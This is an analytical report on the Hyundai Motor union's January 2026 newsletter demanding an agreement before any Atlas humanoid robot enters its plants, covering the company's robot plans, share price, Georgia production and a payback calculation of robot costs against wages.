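# The Hyundai Motor union's January 2026 letter on Atlas humanoid robots: its demands, the responses and the outcome

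## The robot plan and the union before 22 January 2026

Hyundai Motor is South Korea's biggest carmaker, and the union at its Korean plants has about 40,000 members. On 22 January 2026 the union warned them in a newsletter that a humanoid robot called Atlas would bring a shock to employment. It declared that not one Atlas could enter the workplace without an agreement between labour and management (The Asia Business Daily, 2026). A humanoid robot is built roughly like a person, with two legs, two arms and hands, so that it can work in places laid out for people. Atlas comes from Boston Dynamics, an American robotics company that Hyundai acquired in 2021.

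Seventeen days before the newsletter, Hyundai Motor Group announced at a trade show in Las Vegas that it would mass-produce Atlas and use it to build cars. The group is a conglomerate of about 250,000 employees whose companies include the carmakers Hyundai Motor and Kia, the parts maker Hyundai Mobis and the logistics firm Hyundai Glovis. The union bargains only with Hyundai Motor.

### The announcement of 5 January

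In its release for the 2026 Consumer Electronics Show (CES), a yearly technology fair in Las Vegas, Hyundai Motor Group (2026) set out a timetable for Atlas. The robots first practise movements such as lifts and turns at a new training centre in the United States, due to open in 2026. From 2028 they work at Hyundai Motor Group Metaplant America, the group's car factory near Savannah, Georgia, on parts sequencing, which means sorting parts into the order the assembly line needs them. By 2030 they move on to assembling components, and later to jobs with heavy loads and repetitive motions. Data from the factory floor goes back to the training centre, and the group extends the robots to a new process only after checking safety and quality on the previous one.

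In the release, the group named only one car factory for Atlas, the Georgia plant. It gave no date for using the robot in any Korean plant, but did not rule out doing so. It wrote of integrating Atlas "across its global network" and of scaling up across entire production sites once the robot had proved itself. Boston Dynamics (2026) said in its own release the same day that Hyundai was preparing to deploy tens of thousands of Boston Dynamics robots in Hyundai factories.

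To supply them, the group plans a factory in the United States able to make 30,000 robots a year by 2028. Hyundai Motor Group (2025) had already announced a robot plant of the same capacity on 26 August 2025, as part of a $26 billion investment in the United States. The CES announcement added a finished product and a list of jobs with dates. Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* treats all the robots as Atlas humanoids and places their production at the Georgia site, but the two companies wrote only of "robots" and named no site. The total could include other Boston Dynamics robots, such as Spot, a four-legged inspection robot, and Stretch, which unloads boxes in warehouses. The 30,000 figure is also the factory's planned capacity rather than a forecast of its output.

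Production of Atlas began on a much smaller scale. Boston Dynamics said it would start immediately at its Boston headquarters, and that all Atlas robots built in 2026 were already promised to Hyundai's training centre and Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory whose models are to help control the robot. Other customers would have to wait until early 2027.

Boston Dynamics' sales sheet for Atlas, *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2026), lists the robot as 1.9 metres tall and 90 kilograms, with a reach of 2.3 metres. The press releases gave its lifting strength as 50 kilograms, but the sheet lists that as a momentary maximum. Atlas can sustain 30 kilograms, or 20 with one hand. A battery lasts four hours, or two with heavy lifting, and Atlas then walks to a charging station and swaps it in three minutes. If these figures are right, the robot would spend about 35 minutes changing batteries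 in 24 hours of heavy lifting, plus the time it takes to walk to the station. The group says most tasks take less than a day to teach, and Boston Dynamics says that once one Atlas has learned a task, the whole fleet can do it.

Car factories have used robots for decades, mostly for welding, painting and stamping, and usually behind fences. In its Atlas sheet, Boston Dynamics lists "fenceless guarding" and human detection among the robot's safety features, and promises customers that it can use the same workstations and equipment as their staff. This appeals to factory owners who do not want to rebuild a line, but it also means that Atlas is designed to fit where a person now works.

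All of these figures come from the manufacturer, and the show did little to test them. The Atlas that walked and danced on stage was a prototype. According to George (2026) in *Hyundai's Robot Bet Raises A Big Question*, Hyundai officials admitted that someone backstage was steering it by remote control. The production model stood next to it and did not move. Atlas had recently been through a trial at the Georgia plant, according to The Asia Business Daily (2026), but this was not regular work on a line.

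### What Jang Jaehoon said about jobs

Reporters raised the question of jobs on the day of the announcement, well before the union did. Jang Jaehoon, the group's vice chairman (its English releases spell his name Jaehoon Chang), said he understood the worry about job security. He added that working with robots in a way that was right for people "means we probably need more jobs". In George's account, these were jobs for people to "guide, supervise and maintain" the machines. The Korean press carried a similar message. The Asia Business Daily reported Jang as saying that people would move to higher-value work instead of losing their jobs to robots, which would take over the simple, repetitive or dangerous tasks that people tend to avoid.

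Heung-Soo Kim, who oversees global strategy, tied robot labour to the company's next generation of factories rather than its current labour plans. Juncheul Jung, the head of manufacturing, said that labour makes up about 5% to 10% of the cost of making a vehicle, and that buyers should not expect much cheaper cars.

Jang's forecast may be right for the group as a whole, but he does not say in either report how many new jobs there would be, in which country, or whether the people who now sort parts would get them. A technician's job at an American robot factory would count as a new job in Jang's sense, but it would not help a line worker in Ulsan whose task Atlas had taken over. He was also making a prediction, qualified with "probably", and not a commitment that a union could hold the company to.

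### The share price

Investors strongly favored the plan. Hyundai Motor's stock had long lagged its results. Between 2014 and 2024, the company's operating profit grew by nearly 71% but its market value grew by only 20%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Overtakes LG Energy Solution to Claim Third in Market Cap* (2026). Many investors expected older carmakers to lose out to Tesla and other companies working on self-driving cars. After CES, they began to value Hyundai as a company in "physical AI", the industry's name for AI that controls machines in the physical world.

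Hyundai Motor's shares ended 2025 at about 296,500 won, according to Financial News' *Atlas backflips, the game has changed* (2026). On 19 January the company overtook the battery maker LG Energy Solution to become the third most valuable on the Korean exchange, its first time in the top three since June 2019. The next day its market value passed 100 trillion won for the first time during trading. On 21 January the shares rose another 15% to close at 549,000 won, up 85% in three weeks. Hyundai Motor was then worth about $76.4 billion and had passed General Motors to become the world's fourth most valuable carmaker, according to Transport Topics' *Hyundai's Value Leaps Past GM's on Robotics*.

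Part of this was a bet on robots as a product, since Hyundai Motor holds an effective stake of about 28% in Boston Dynamics and Kia another 17%. Analysts also expected gains from using the robots in Hyundai's own plants. Kang Seong-jin of KB Securities, who raised his target price from 310,000 to 800,000 won, expected Boston Dynamics to be the turning point for productivity at Hyundai Motor. Others pointed to the data on real factory work that Hyundai and Kia can collect at their plants and use to train the robots. Higher productivity can mean building more cars with the same workforce or the same number with fewer workers. Shareholders gain either way, but the second means fewer jobs. By the eve of the union's newsletter, the market had put a high value on a plan that the company was describing to its workers as a source of more jobs.

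### The Georgia plant and US tariffs

The factory where Atlas is to start work was expanding for reasons unrelated to humanoids. Hyundai held the $7.6 billion plant's grand opening on 26 March 2025, about six months after the first cars came off the line, and announced that it would raise planned capacity from 300,000 to 500,000 vehicles a year. On the same day, President Trump announced a 25% tariff on imported cars. José Muñoz, Hyundai Motor's chief executive, told reporters that the plant "couldn't come at a better time", since the cars it built would be exempt, Newsday (2025) reported. Before the opening, Fortune (2025) had noted that Muñoz saw local production as the best way around new tariffs.

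In September 2025, Hyundai Motor Company (2025) said a second phase would add the 200,000 vehicles by 2028, cost $2.7 billion and create 3,000 jobs. Hyundai confirmed this only weeks after a federal immigration raid at the site had led to hundreds of arrests, which suggests it was firmly committed to the expansion.

Cars built in Georgia avoid the import tariff on cars shipped from Ulsan, so Hyundai has a reason to make more of its American cars in the United States whether or not Atlas ever works. If production in Korea falls in the coming years, it will be hard to tell how much of the fall is due to robots and how much to tariffs. Hyundai presented the new capacity as part of its growth toward worldwide sales of 5.55 million vehicles by 2030. Korean output could hold steady if the total grows, but the announcements do not establish whether it will. The union's members work in Korea, so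 it can stop the lines in Ulsan but has no members on the line where the first Atlas robots are due.

When the Georgia plant opened, hundreds of robots stamped, welded and painted there and parked the finished cars, while people worked on the assembly line. More than 1,200 people worked at the plant then, and Hyundai had planned for 8,500 at the site even before the expansion. The two jobs on Atlas's timetable, parts sequencing and component assembly, would take robots further into work that people had so far done.

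### The union

The Hyundai Motor union is formally a branch of the Korean Metal Workers' Union (KMWU), a national union. The KMWU had 190,000 members in 2023 and belongs to the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, according to *Hyundai Motor, Hanwha Ocean, HD Hyundai unions shun massive protest* (Park, 2023). The branch does not always follow the KMWU. It stayed out of the nationwide strike covered in that article but joined another a few weeks later.

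The union is the largest at a single workplace in Korea, and other companies in the group use its wage deals as a benchmark, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Emboldened by the Yellow Envelope Act, Hyundai Motor Union Launches First Strike*. Its members work at plants in Ulsan, Jeonju and Asan, among other sites. The main plant is in Ulsan, a south-eastern port city. In 2013 the South China Morning Post credited the union's wage deals for much of the city's income per head, then the highest in the country. Membership fell by nearly a fifth in under five years, from 48,749 in December 2021 to 39,638 by the time of a vote reported in Choi (2026), *Hyundai Motor union approves tentative wage agreement, with 61.55% in favor*. No humanoid robots were working in any of the plants during that period.

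The union dates from 1987 and went on strike in all but four of the years up to 2013. Hyundai's count of annual strike hours, reported in Money Today's *Wages Drop by 1.92 Million Won, Severance Pay by 14.01 Million Won* (2026), fell from 164 in 2012 to 36.5 by 2015, rose to 212 in 2016, then fell to 172 in 2017 and 18 in 2018. Hyundai compiled the figures for a booklet meant to talk its employees out of striking, but strike hours are simple to count. In 2016 nearly 50,000 workers walked out for a whole day, the first full strike since 2004.

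The union did not strike over wage deals from 2019 to 2024. Its members did stop work for other reasons, for four hours in July 2023 as part of a KMWU general strike and on two days in December 2024 to protest President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law. Newspapers that called the September 2025 strike the first in seven years meant the first over a wage deal.

In that strike, each shift stopped for two hours on 3 and 4 September and four hours on 5 September, a total of 16 hours across both shifts. Hyundai lost production of about 7,000 vehicles and 300 billion won in sales, according to an estimate in The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Union Launches Strike for Second Consecutive Year*. The union wanted a larger pay rise, a four-and-a-half-day working week, and a retirement age of up to 64 instead of 60. Four days after the last stoppage, the two sides reached a tentative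 deal that added 100,000 won to base pay and included a bonus of 450% plus 15.8 million won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Reaches Tentative Wage Deal for This Year*. They postponed the retirement age issue to the next year's talks. The location of future work was already a concern, months before CES. The company also agreed to promote production of core parts for its next-generation powertrains at Korean plants, partly to keep employment there stable.

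In December 2025 the members elected a new branch head, Lee Jong-cheol, with 54.6% of the vote. Lee had joined Hyundai in 1996 and was known as a hardliner. The Asia Business Daily's *Jongchul Lee Elected as the 11th Hyundai Motor Union Branch Chief* lists his promises as a 35-hour week, higher severance pay for long service, a bonus of 800% and more hiring. None of these concerned robots, but a shorter week and more hiring both mean more workers for the same number of cars. Within a month of the vote, Hyundai was in Las Vegas presenting Atlas, a robot that could let the company build cars with fewer workers.

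## What the letter of 22 January said and demanded

The January letter was a newsletter, in Korean a *sosikji*, that the Hyundai Motor branch of the KMWU wrote for its own members. Two Korean technology outlets called it that on the afternoon it came out, a Thursday. 김 (2026), in *현대차 노조, 아틀라스 제동…“노사 합의 없인 1대도 안돼”*, covered it for ETNews, and 김 (2026), in *현대차 노조 "아틀라스 공장 투입? 합의 없인 1대도 안돼"*, for ZDNet Korea, with a picture of the newsletter. (The reporters are different people who share the surname Kim.)

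Other outlets described the same text differently. Yang and Jin (2026), in *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan*, called it an internal letter that Reuters had reviewed, though it was hardly secret, since ZDNet Korea ran a picture of it the afternoon it came out. The Korea Times (2026) called it a statement. The Indian agency IANS, citing South Korea's Yonhap, reported in *Hyundai Union Vows to Block Humanoid Robots on Assembly Lines* (2026) that the union had made the remarks on its website on Friday the 23rd.

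The union wrote the letter for its members, but parts of it were plainly aimed at management. The line about robots ends with *myeongsimhara*, a blunt imperative meaning "bear this in mind". Reuters translated it as "Remember that", which could pass for a reminder to members. ETNews introduced the line as a warning and also quoted a threat that the English reports left out: if the company wants labour relations to break down, the union will show it how that ends.

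A newsletter is also less formal than a bargaining proposal. Union leaders use it to state their position to members, and this leadership was new, as members had elected Lee Jong-cheol only the month before. The passages reporters quoted contain no draft clause or deadline for a reply.

### Who reported it first

Reuters probably reported the letter before ETNews and ZDNet Korea, whose stories are timestamped 16:33 and 16:34 Seoul time. Business Recorder, a Pakistani newspaper, republished the Reuters story as *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026), with a timestamp of 11:59 a.m. and no time zone. Since the paper is Pakistani, the time is probably local, which would be 15:59 in Seoul, 34 minutes before the ETNews report. If it is GMT, the copy dates from 20:59 in Seoul, after both Korean reports. Other outlets may also have published before Reuters.

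The order matters mainly for judging the translations. Reuters worked from the letter itself, not from Korean press reports, so its English version is useful where those reports seem to have shortened the text.

By the next afternoon, the regulatory news service MLex had reported the story. *AI robots to bring 'employment shocks,' Hyundai Motor's South Korea union warns* (Yoo, 2026) called the warning the first clear sign of resistance by a major South Korean union to the spread of AI.

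### The forecast of "employment shocks"

In the Korean reports, the union says in a single sentence that an employment shock is to be expected if robots enter the production site. Korean nouns need no plural ending, so Reuters could write "employment shocks" where others wrote "an employment shock". The Korea Times called the shock "huge", a word missing from the quotations in ETNews and ZDNet Korea. In the IANS version, the new robot had "sent shockwaves through the auto industry", which describes the reaction to Atlas and not a predicted effect on jobs.

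The accounts also differ over scale, which matters more for understanding what the union meant. Lee (2026), in *When Atlas Enters the Factory, Is Korean Society Ready?*, quoted the newsletter as expecting the shock from the "mass production and deployment" of Atlas, and Yoo wrote of "large-scale installations". The same-day Korean reports mention only deployment. If Lee and Yoo are closer to the original, the union was predicting harm from large numbers of robots, and a few machines sorting parts would not be enough to show whether it was right.

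The union wanted a say from the first robot. The quoted passages give no reason, but one possible reason is the fleet-wide learning that Boston Dynamics promises. Once one robot had learned a job in a plant, all the others could do it too, so a union that waited until there were many robots would be bargaining after the company had settled whether robots would do that job.

The union did not say how many jobs the shock would eliminate, by when or in which kind of work. It also did not say whether members would lose their jobs or Hyundai would hire fewer people as older workers retired. Membership was already falling without humanoids, so a further slow decline after Atlas arrived would show little about the robot's effect. The warning is too vague to test as a prediction, but it works better as a reason for wanting early negotiations.

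### The charge about labour costs and profit

Reuters paraphrased the union as accusing Hyundai of seeking to boost profits by using robots to reduce its workforce. The Korean quotations are narrower about the method. 김 of ZDNet Korea quoted the union as saying that the deployment of AI robots "to cut labour costs" was coming into view. ETNews also reported the claim that robots would probably lead to staff cuts, but as the reporter's summary of the union's argument.

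A company can cut labour costs without cutting existing staff, by hiring fewer people or needing less overtime. If Hyundai had promised that nobody would be dismissed because of Atlas, it would have answered much of the charge as Reuters worded it, but only part of the charge in the Korean text.

In its accusation about profit, the union wrote that the savings from robots would give a good *myeongbun* to "capitalists" who want to maximise profit over the long run. A *myeongbun* is a respectable reason that someone can give in public for doing what they want to do. The Korea Times translated the word as "excuse", which usually suggests a false reason, though a *myeongbun* need not be false. The Asia Business Daily translated it as "justification". Korea JoongAng Daily's *이미 짐 나르는 테슬라 옵티머스, 현대차 공장 문턱도 못 넘은 아틀라스* (2026) also used "justification", but replaced "capitalists" with "a profit-seeking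 company" and added that the justification was for not hiring people. The Reuters report omitted the phrase, including the class language that sets the tone of the Korean passage.

The letter's argument is a strange one for a union to make when read with the Korean word in mind. The union supported its charge by comparing the yearly pay of three workers with the upkeep of one robot, which was far lower. In the passages the press quoted, it did not claim that Atlas would be unreliable or too slow for factory work. It largely accepted Hyundai's account of what the robot could do and objected to what the company would do with it. A reader who accepted the figures could easily conclude that Hyundai ought to buy the robots.

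### The remark on the share price

The union also commented on Hyundai's share price. ETNews quoted it as saying that Hyundai's main business is making and selling cars, but that the key reason for the surge in its shares was that investors were revaluing it as a physical AI and robot company. The Asia Business Daily reported that the union said of this, "We don't know whether to laugh or cry."

The facts in this passage are right, and analysts explained the rise similarly. The letter added the perspective of its readers, the factory workers who build the cars that still bring in most of the company's business. They had just watched investors reward Hyundai for a machine that might one day do their work. 김 of ETNews read the passage as a sign of fear about job security and a reorganisation of labour. But the passage does not show that investors expected job cuts, because part of the rise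 was a bet on selling robots to other companies.

In the Reuters report, Yang and Jin reduced most of this to a contrast. They wrote that the plan had sent the shares to record highs, but that the union said it was "not welcome news for workers". The other English versions are stronger. The Asia Business Daily says the deployment of Atlas is unwelcome to workers "no matter the circumstances", and The Korea Times says workers will welcome it "under no circumstances". The sentence describes how workers feel, although on its own it sounds like a refusal to consider Atlas on any terms. The union stated separately what it would and would not accept.

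### Georgia and the two Korean plants

The union wrote that Hyundai had moved production to its Georgia plant, leaving two of its Korean plants short of cars to build and threatening job stability there. This was the only harm the union described as already happening, and it did not involve humanoid robots. Reuters, ETNews and IANS all reported the claim, but none named the two plants. Readers could not check it without the names or a figure for the lost production. The union did not say that anyone had lost a job.

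The union cited the planned growth of Hyundai's Georgia plant as evidence of what was to come. The Korea Times quoted it as saying that the plant's "annual capacity" was below 100,000 vehicles and would rise to more than 500,000 by 2028. The lower figure cannot be capacity, because Hyundai had planned for a capacity of 300,000 even before the expansion. The IANS report has "annual output" instead, and 김 of ZDNet Korea also wrote that the plant was producing only about 100,000 cars a year. The lower figure is therefore almost certainly production, and the higher one capacity.

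| | Starting figure | 2028 figure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The union's comparison | under 100,000 cars built a year | capacity of 500,000 | more than 400,000 |
| Capacity only | planned capacity of 300,000 | capacity of 500,000 | 200,000 |

The union's comparison has some merit, because the number of cars Georgia actually builds affects Korean plants. But the Georgia factory will produce 500,000 cars only if it runs at full capacity. The union also treated the expansion as proof that Hyundai intended to move a large part of its Korean production abroad. Growth in Georgia alone does not show this, because the letter's figures do not separate cars that replace Korean exports from additional sales.

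The Korean text of the letter ties the transfer of production overseas to the introduction of new technology, which the union glossed as "robot automation". In the sentence that ETNews put first, the union called both *ilbang tonghaeng*, or "one-way traffic", its term for decisions that management takes without an agreement. ZDNet Korea also quoted the union as saying that the company was openly ignoring it. The link would have been hard for English-speaking readers to see, because Reuters put overseas production under a separate heading on tariffs and American production, and IANS introduced it with the word "separately".

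The letter made the same complaint about both decisions, that Hyundai had made them alone. It can look in English like a protest mainly against robots, with a lesser complaint about America. But in ETNews, the threat about a breakdown in labour relations comes directly after the passage on the two Korean plants, not after the line about robots. If the reporter kept the letter's order, the union's harshest words were about car production moving to Georgia.

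### What the union demanded

Every outlet carried the central demand, but they did not all give it the same scope.

| Report | Which robots | Where | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Jin (Reuters) | any "robot using new technology" | "the workplace" | labour-management agreement |
| 김 (ETNews) and 김 (ZDNet Korea), translated | any robot | the site (*hyeonjang*) | labour-management agreement |
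| The Korea Times | any robot | "worksites" | agreement between union and management |
| IANS, citing Yonhap | any "humanoid robot" | "the production lines" | labour-management agreement |
| Korea JoongAng Daily | any "Atlas robot" | "the factory floor" | none in this sentence |

The last row changes the meaning most. Korea JoongAng Daily reported an unconditional declaration that no Atlas would be allowed onto the factory floor, and said that the union was "rejecting" AI-powered robots. Someone who read only that part would think the union wanted a ban, but further down, the same article quotes the union as refusing to tolerate a "unilateral push" without consensus.

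In the letter, the union opposed robots only where there was no agreement, so it was not demanding a ban. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, read the January text the same way in its account of the July strike, *第一场“人类大战人形机器人”，发生在汽车工厂* (2026), saying that the union wanted a formal right to negotiate before deployment rather than a permanent prohibition. Huxiu added that the union wanted guarantees on jobs, wages and transfers settled in advance. That probably reflects the union's position by the summer, because the January quotations include no such terms.

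The KMWU gave a similar reading of the letter on 29 January, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Says 'The World Is Coming Anyway'... Metal Workers' Union Responds*. It said that the branch had objected to management bypassing the union and had requested discussions in line with the collective agreement, the binding contract on working conditions. This supports the view that the letter was not a call for a ban. But the KMWU was answering public criticism by then and had reason to make the demand sound mild. A request for discussions is much weaker than the letter's demand that no robot come in until the union agrees.

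The Korean word in that line is *hapui*, an agreement that both sides reach. The similar-looking word *hyeobui* means consultation, in which management hears the union's opinion and may then go ahead anyway. Translation can easily obscure the difference. The IANS report opens by saying that the union opposes deployment "without prior consultation", then quotes it as insisting on an agreement. By demanding *hapui*, the union was asking for a veto, whether or not it had a legal right to one.

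A veto can have the same effect as a ban if the union never agrees to the robots. But the union could also give its consent in exchange for job guarantees or higher pay from Hyundai. A union leader who wanted such a deal would have reason to sound just as unyielding in January as one who wanted to keep Atlas out.

### What the demand left undefined

The union can hardly have meant "not a single robot" literally, since that would cover even a new welding arm. The Reuters version narrows the demand with the phrase "using new technology". This phrase probably comes from the original, since Reuters had the letter and ETNews quotes the union on "new technology" in another sentence. But it is still vague, and could include Spot or an ordinary robot arm running new AI software. The reports that limit the demand to humanoids or to Atlas are clearer, but journalists may have added that limit themselves.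 The quotation marks are not a reliable guide to the exact words, since ETNews alone prints two different versions of the key sentence as direct speech.

The place the demand covers is just as uncertain. *Hyeonjang* means the site where the work happens, so "workplace" is a fair translation and "production lines" is narrower. The difference could matter for parts sequencing, the first job on Atlas's timetable. A company could argue that a robot doing this job is not on a production line, but it would still need the union's agreement if the demand covers the whole workplace.

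The union did not say which country's plants it meant. It probably meant the Korean plants, where its members work. In that case the demand would not affect the first Atlas robots in Georgia, only a later deployment that had no date. The company could also still build more cars abroad with robots and fewer in Korea without them, a danger the union raised in its next newsletter a week later. If the demand also covered Georgia, the union was claiming a veto over a factory where it has no members.

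The biggest gap in the quoted passages is the terms of the agreement. The union does not specify there whether it wants a promise to keep the number of jobs, retraining for the people whose tasks Atlas takes over, or a share of the savings. It also does not specify whether one agreement could cover every robot or Hyundai would need another for each new process, or whether a short trial would count as a robot entering the workplace. Such vagueness is normal in a newsletter and can be useful at the start of a negotiation. But it meant that on 22 January Hyundai knew the union considered its consent necessary and did not know what terms the union would accept.

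## The letter's comparison of robot costs and wages

The Asia Business Daily's *Atlas Stalled by Labor Union... Optimus Already Deployed* (2026) quotes the union's January letter as saying that three workers "operating 24 hours a day", each paid 100 million won a year, cost the company 300 million won annually, whereas a robot costs only its maintenance once the company has bought it. The union was comparing one robot with the three people who fill a single job over a full day in eight-hour shifts.

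Live in the Future's *Boston Dynamics Makes 4 Robots a Month. Hyundai Wants 30,000 a Year* (2026), citing the technology site TechSpot, reports that union analysts calculated an operating cost of about 300 million won a year for each Atlas, but that figure is the pay of the three workers. The union's argument depends on a robot costing less to run than the workers it replaces.

### Where the January figures came from

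Several other numbers circulated with the letter, and most of them came from unnamed analysts.

| Item | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of one worker | 100 million won a year | the union |
| Full cost of one worker | about 130 million won a year | press report, no clear source |
| Price of one Atlas | $130,000, or about 200 million won | unnamed analysts |
| Upkeep of one Atlas | 14 million won a year | unnamed analysts, though two reports credit the union |
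| Time for most customers to recover their investment | within two years | Boston Dynamics |

The Korea Times' *‘Yellow envelope law’ meets age of robot workers* gives the company's cost per employee as 130 million won. The article does not break this figure down, but it probably includes insurance and benefits on top of pay, which would explain why it is higher than the union's 100 million.

The Asia Business Daily attributed the $130,000 price to "the financial sector". According to Live in the Future's *$5.07 an Hour*, the Wall Street Journal later attributed the same price to a South Korean government research institute. Neither account names Hyundai or Boston Dynamics as the source. At January's exchange rate of roughly 1,450 won to the dollar, $130,000 was about 190 million won, so the Korean figure of 200 million is rounded up slightly.

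The origin of the upkeep figure is less clear. The Korea Times attributed it to "some industry analysts" and The Asia Business Daily to industry and securities sources. Two other reports credit the union. Lee wrote that the union cited 14 million won, along with a purchase price equal to two or three years of a worker's pay, and Live in the Future attributes an upkeep figure of $9,500, about the same sum, to "Hyundai union filings". Lee's article came out ten days after the letter, and its English version is a machine translation, so it may have merged the letter with estimates from the press. The union may also have copied the analysts' number. Neither report explains how the union would have calculated the cost of maintaining an Atlas.

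The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors* reported the company's sales claim that most customers should see a return on their investment within two years. By October, iNews24's *차 만들던 공장, 로봇 키운다* (2026) described the two years as a target set by Hyundai Motor Group.

### How long a robot takes to pay for itself

The usual way to test such a claim is to work out the payback time, the number of years before the savings from a machine equal its price:

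payback time = price ÷ (yearly wages saved − yearly upkeep)

If one Atlas replaces one worker, the payback period is about 1.7 years (200 ÷ (130 − 14), in millions of won). If it replaces three, as in the letter, the period falls to about six months (200 ÷ (390 − 14)).

Three workers per robot is too many for Hyundai's factories. Edaily, a Korean business newspaper, reports that many Hyundai and Kia plants, including those in South Korea, work two shifts. Two people fill each post there, and a robot working through the night would have no running line to supply. The union therefore overstated the saving, but a robot replacing two workers would still pay for itself in about 0.8 years (200 ÷ (260 − 14), in millions of won). At the union's lower wage figure of 100 million won, payback takes 2.3 years for one worker and 1.1 years for two.

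These calculations assume that Atlas works as fast as a person. At half that pace it saves half the wages, and the payback period for replacing one worker rises to 200 ÷ (65 − 14), or 3.9 years. Even this estimate may be too optimistic. Hyundai could use two slow robots to replace one person in parts sequencing, but a robot that takes twice as long as a fixed-speed assembly line allows is useless there.

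The price could also be too low. Notebookcheck's *Replacing workers with Atlas humanoid robots may not be feasible* put the cost of making the latest Atlas at a reported $300,000 (about 435 million won at January's exchange rate), without naming a source. It said cheaper joint motors could cut this to $130,000 by 2030.

| Price and pace | Replaces one shift | Replaces two shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million won, human pace | 1.7 years | 0.8 years |
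| 200 million won, half pace | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 435 million won, human pace | 3.8 years | 1.8 years |
| 435 million won, half pace | 8.5 years | 3.8 years |

Upkeep hardly matters by comparison. Doubling it to 28 million won lengthens the first payback in the table from 1.7 years to 2.0.

Notebookcheck nevertheless concluded that even $130,000 was too much to pay to replace a skilled worker, mostly because humanoids lose their balance, overheat at the joints and handle objects imprecisely. These problems are good reasons to doubt that an Atlas can do a skilled worker's job, but they do not make the robot expensive compared with a Korean wage if it can do the job.

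The result is similar at American wages. Live in the Future puts an American car worker's total pay at roughly $80,000 a year, about 116 million won. At that wage, an Atlas that replaced one worker in Georgia would pay for itself in about two years.

### Later estimates of the price

Nobody outside the group could be sure of Atlas's price in January 2026. The previous July, Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai's Georgia plant to use Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid robot from October* (2025) reported that Boston Dynamics had not settled on a price. It also reported speculation of $150,000 or more, based on the $74,500 starting price of Spot.

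Most estimates published after the letter start in the same range and fall steeply as production grows. Koh Tae-bong of iM Securities, interviewed for Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can Hyundai zoom past Toyota in market cap?* (2026), said Atlas was priced at around $150,000. In May, The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group to Deploy 25,000 "Robot Employees" at Auto Plants* gave a production cost of $140,000 at first and $30,000 once output passed 50,000 robots. The article was reporting on a group event for investors, but it does not give a source for these figures.

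Goldman Sachs analysts estimated that the components of one Atlas cost about $74,850 and expected a price of about $120,000 that could drop to $70,000, according to Shin (2026), in *'100 Million' Possible Once Atlas Mass Production Begins in Earnest*. This is the best-founded of the estimates because it rests on a list of components, although it is still a reconstruction by outside analysts.

Supplier figures allow a rough check of the robot's price. Financial News' *30,000 Atlas Units Would Mean 1.4 Trillion Won* (2026) concerns Hyundai Mobis, which makes the robot's actuators, or motorised joints. If the 1.4 trillion won is for actuators alone, they would cost about 47 million won per robot. According to the Asia Business Daily, actuators make up 60% of the cost of building a humanoid, so the whole robot would cost just under 80 million won, or a little over $50,000. That is compatible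 with a price of $70,000 at high volume.

At $70,000, which Shin converts to about 107 million won, an Atlas that replaced one worker would pay for itself in 11 months. The later estimates therefore support the union's argument more strongly than the figures that circulated in January.

Hourly cost estimates are less exact than they look. Esther Yim of Samsung Securities told Korea JoongAng Daily that a humanoid costing $135,000 has an operating cost of $9.40 an hour, and one costing $30,000 only $1.30. The first robot costs 4.5 times as much to buy but about 7 times as much to operate, so Yim must have changed something besides the price, perhaps the robot's working life. Live in the Future calculated $5.07 an hour for an Atlas at $130,000, but $6.42 at the same price in another article, which assumed 16 hours of work every day of the year. Such estimates depend heavily on how many hours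 the robot works, which no factory has yet published for Atlas.

### What the sum leaves out

The most important assumption is that a robot saves a worker's wage. Hyundai saves that wage only if the worker leaves the payroll or if it avoids hiring someone else. Jang Jaehoon had forecast that line workers would move to higher-value work. If Hyundai moved one to a post that it would otherwise have left empty, it would pay for both the robot and the worker, and would have to recover the robot's price through higher output or quality. The quick payback is therefore hard to reconcile with the promise that nobody loses out, unless the savings come from retirements. Koh expected that they would, telling Korea JoongAng Daily that many workers at Ulsan were nearing retirement and that robots could fill the gaps.

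Koh also said that labour makes up over 11% of a manufacturer's production costs in Korea, against about 7% abroad, and that using robots to halve labour costs could boost operating profit by "six percent". Halving them would save about 5.5% of production costs, so he probably meant six percentage points of profit margin, a far larger gain than a 6% rise in profit. Hyundai's estimate of the labour share, 5% to 10%, would make the gain smaller. Both estimates give some support to the letter's charge about profit, since shareholders would gain a good deal.

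Paying people to look after the robots would reduce Hyundai's savings, and neither the union nor the January reports counted this cost. According to The Decoder, Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, expected robots to need human supervision even after they began to replace workers, which he said could be years away. The effect on the payback time depends on how many robots one person can supervise. If a supervisor costs as much as a line worker and Hyundai needs supervisors on both shifts, having one for every ten robots would lengthen payback at the January price from 0.8 years to 0.9. With one for every two robots, payback would take 1.7 years, and with one for each robot, Hyundai would never get its money back.

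Fitting the robots into a factory also costs money. Someone has to connect Atlas to the plant's systems, check that it is safe near people and collect the data to train it, although Boston Dynamics advertises it under the slogan "Deploy without disruption". Shin lists training data and operating expenses among the costs that must fall before humanoids can move beyond pilot projects. Playter told George that the company wanted to offer Atlas by subscription. If it does, outside customers would keep paying for as long as the robot worked, and the letter's contrast between yearly wages and a single purchase would no longer apply to them.

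Downtime could be the largest of these costs. The union's comparison assumes a 24-hour day, which matches the maker's advertising, but the closest real example worked far fewer hours. A humanoid called Figure 02, from the American company Figure AI, worked at BMW's plant in South Carolina for 11 months. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that it worked ten hours a day on weekdays and 1,250 hours in total, which would mean it was idle on nearly half the weekdays. At that rate, it would work about two-thirds of a full-time worker's hours in a year. An Atlas bought at the January price and working those hours at human speed would take about 2.7 years to pay for itself. Figure 02 was a different robot on a trial, so its record is a reason to be cautious about the 24-hour assumption but doesn't predict how many hours Atlas will work. A breakdown can also stop the line behind the robot, which adds to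 the cost of the robot's own lost hours.

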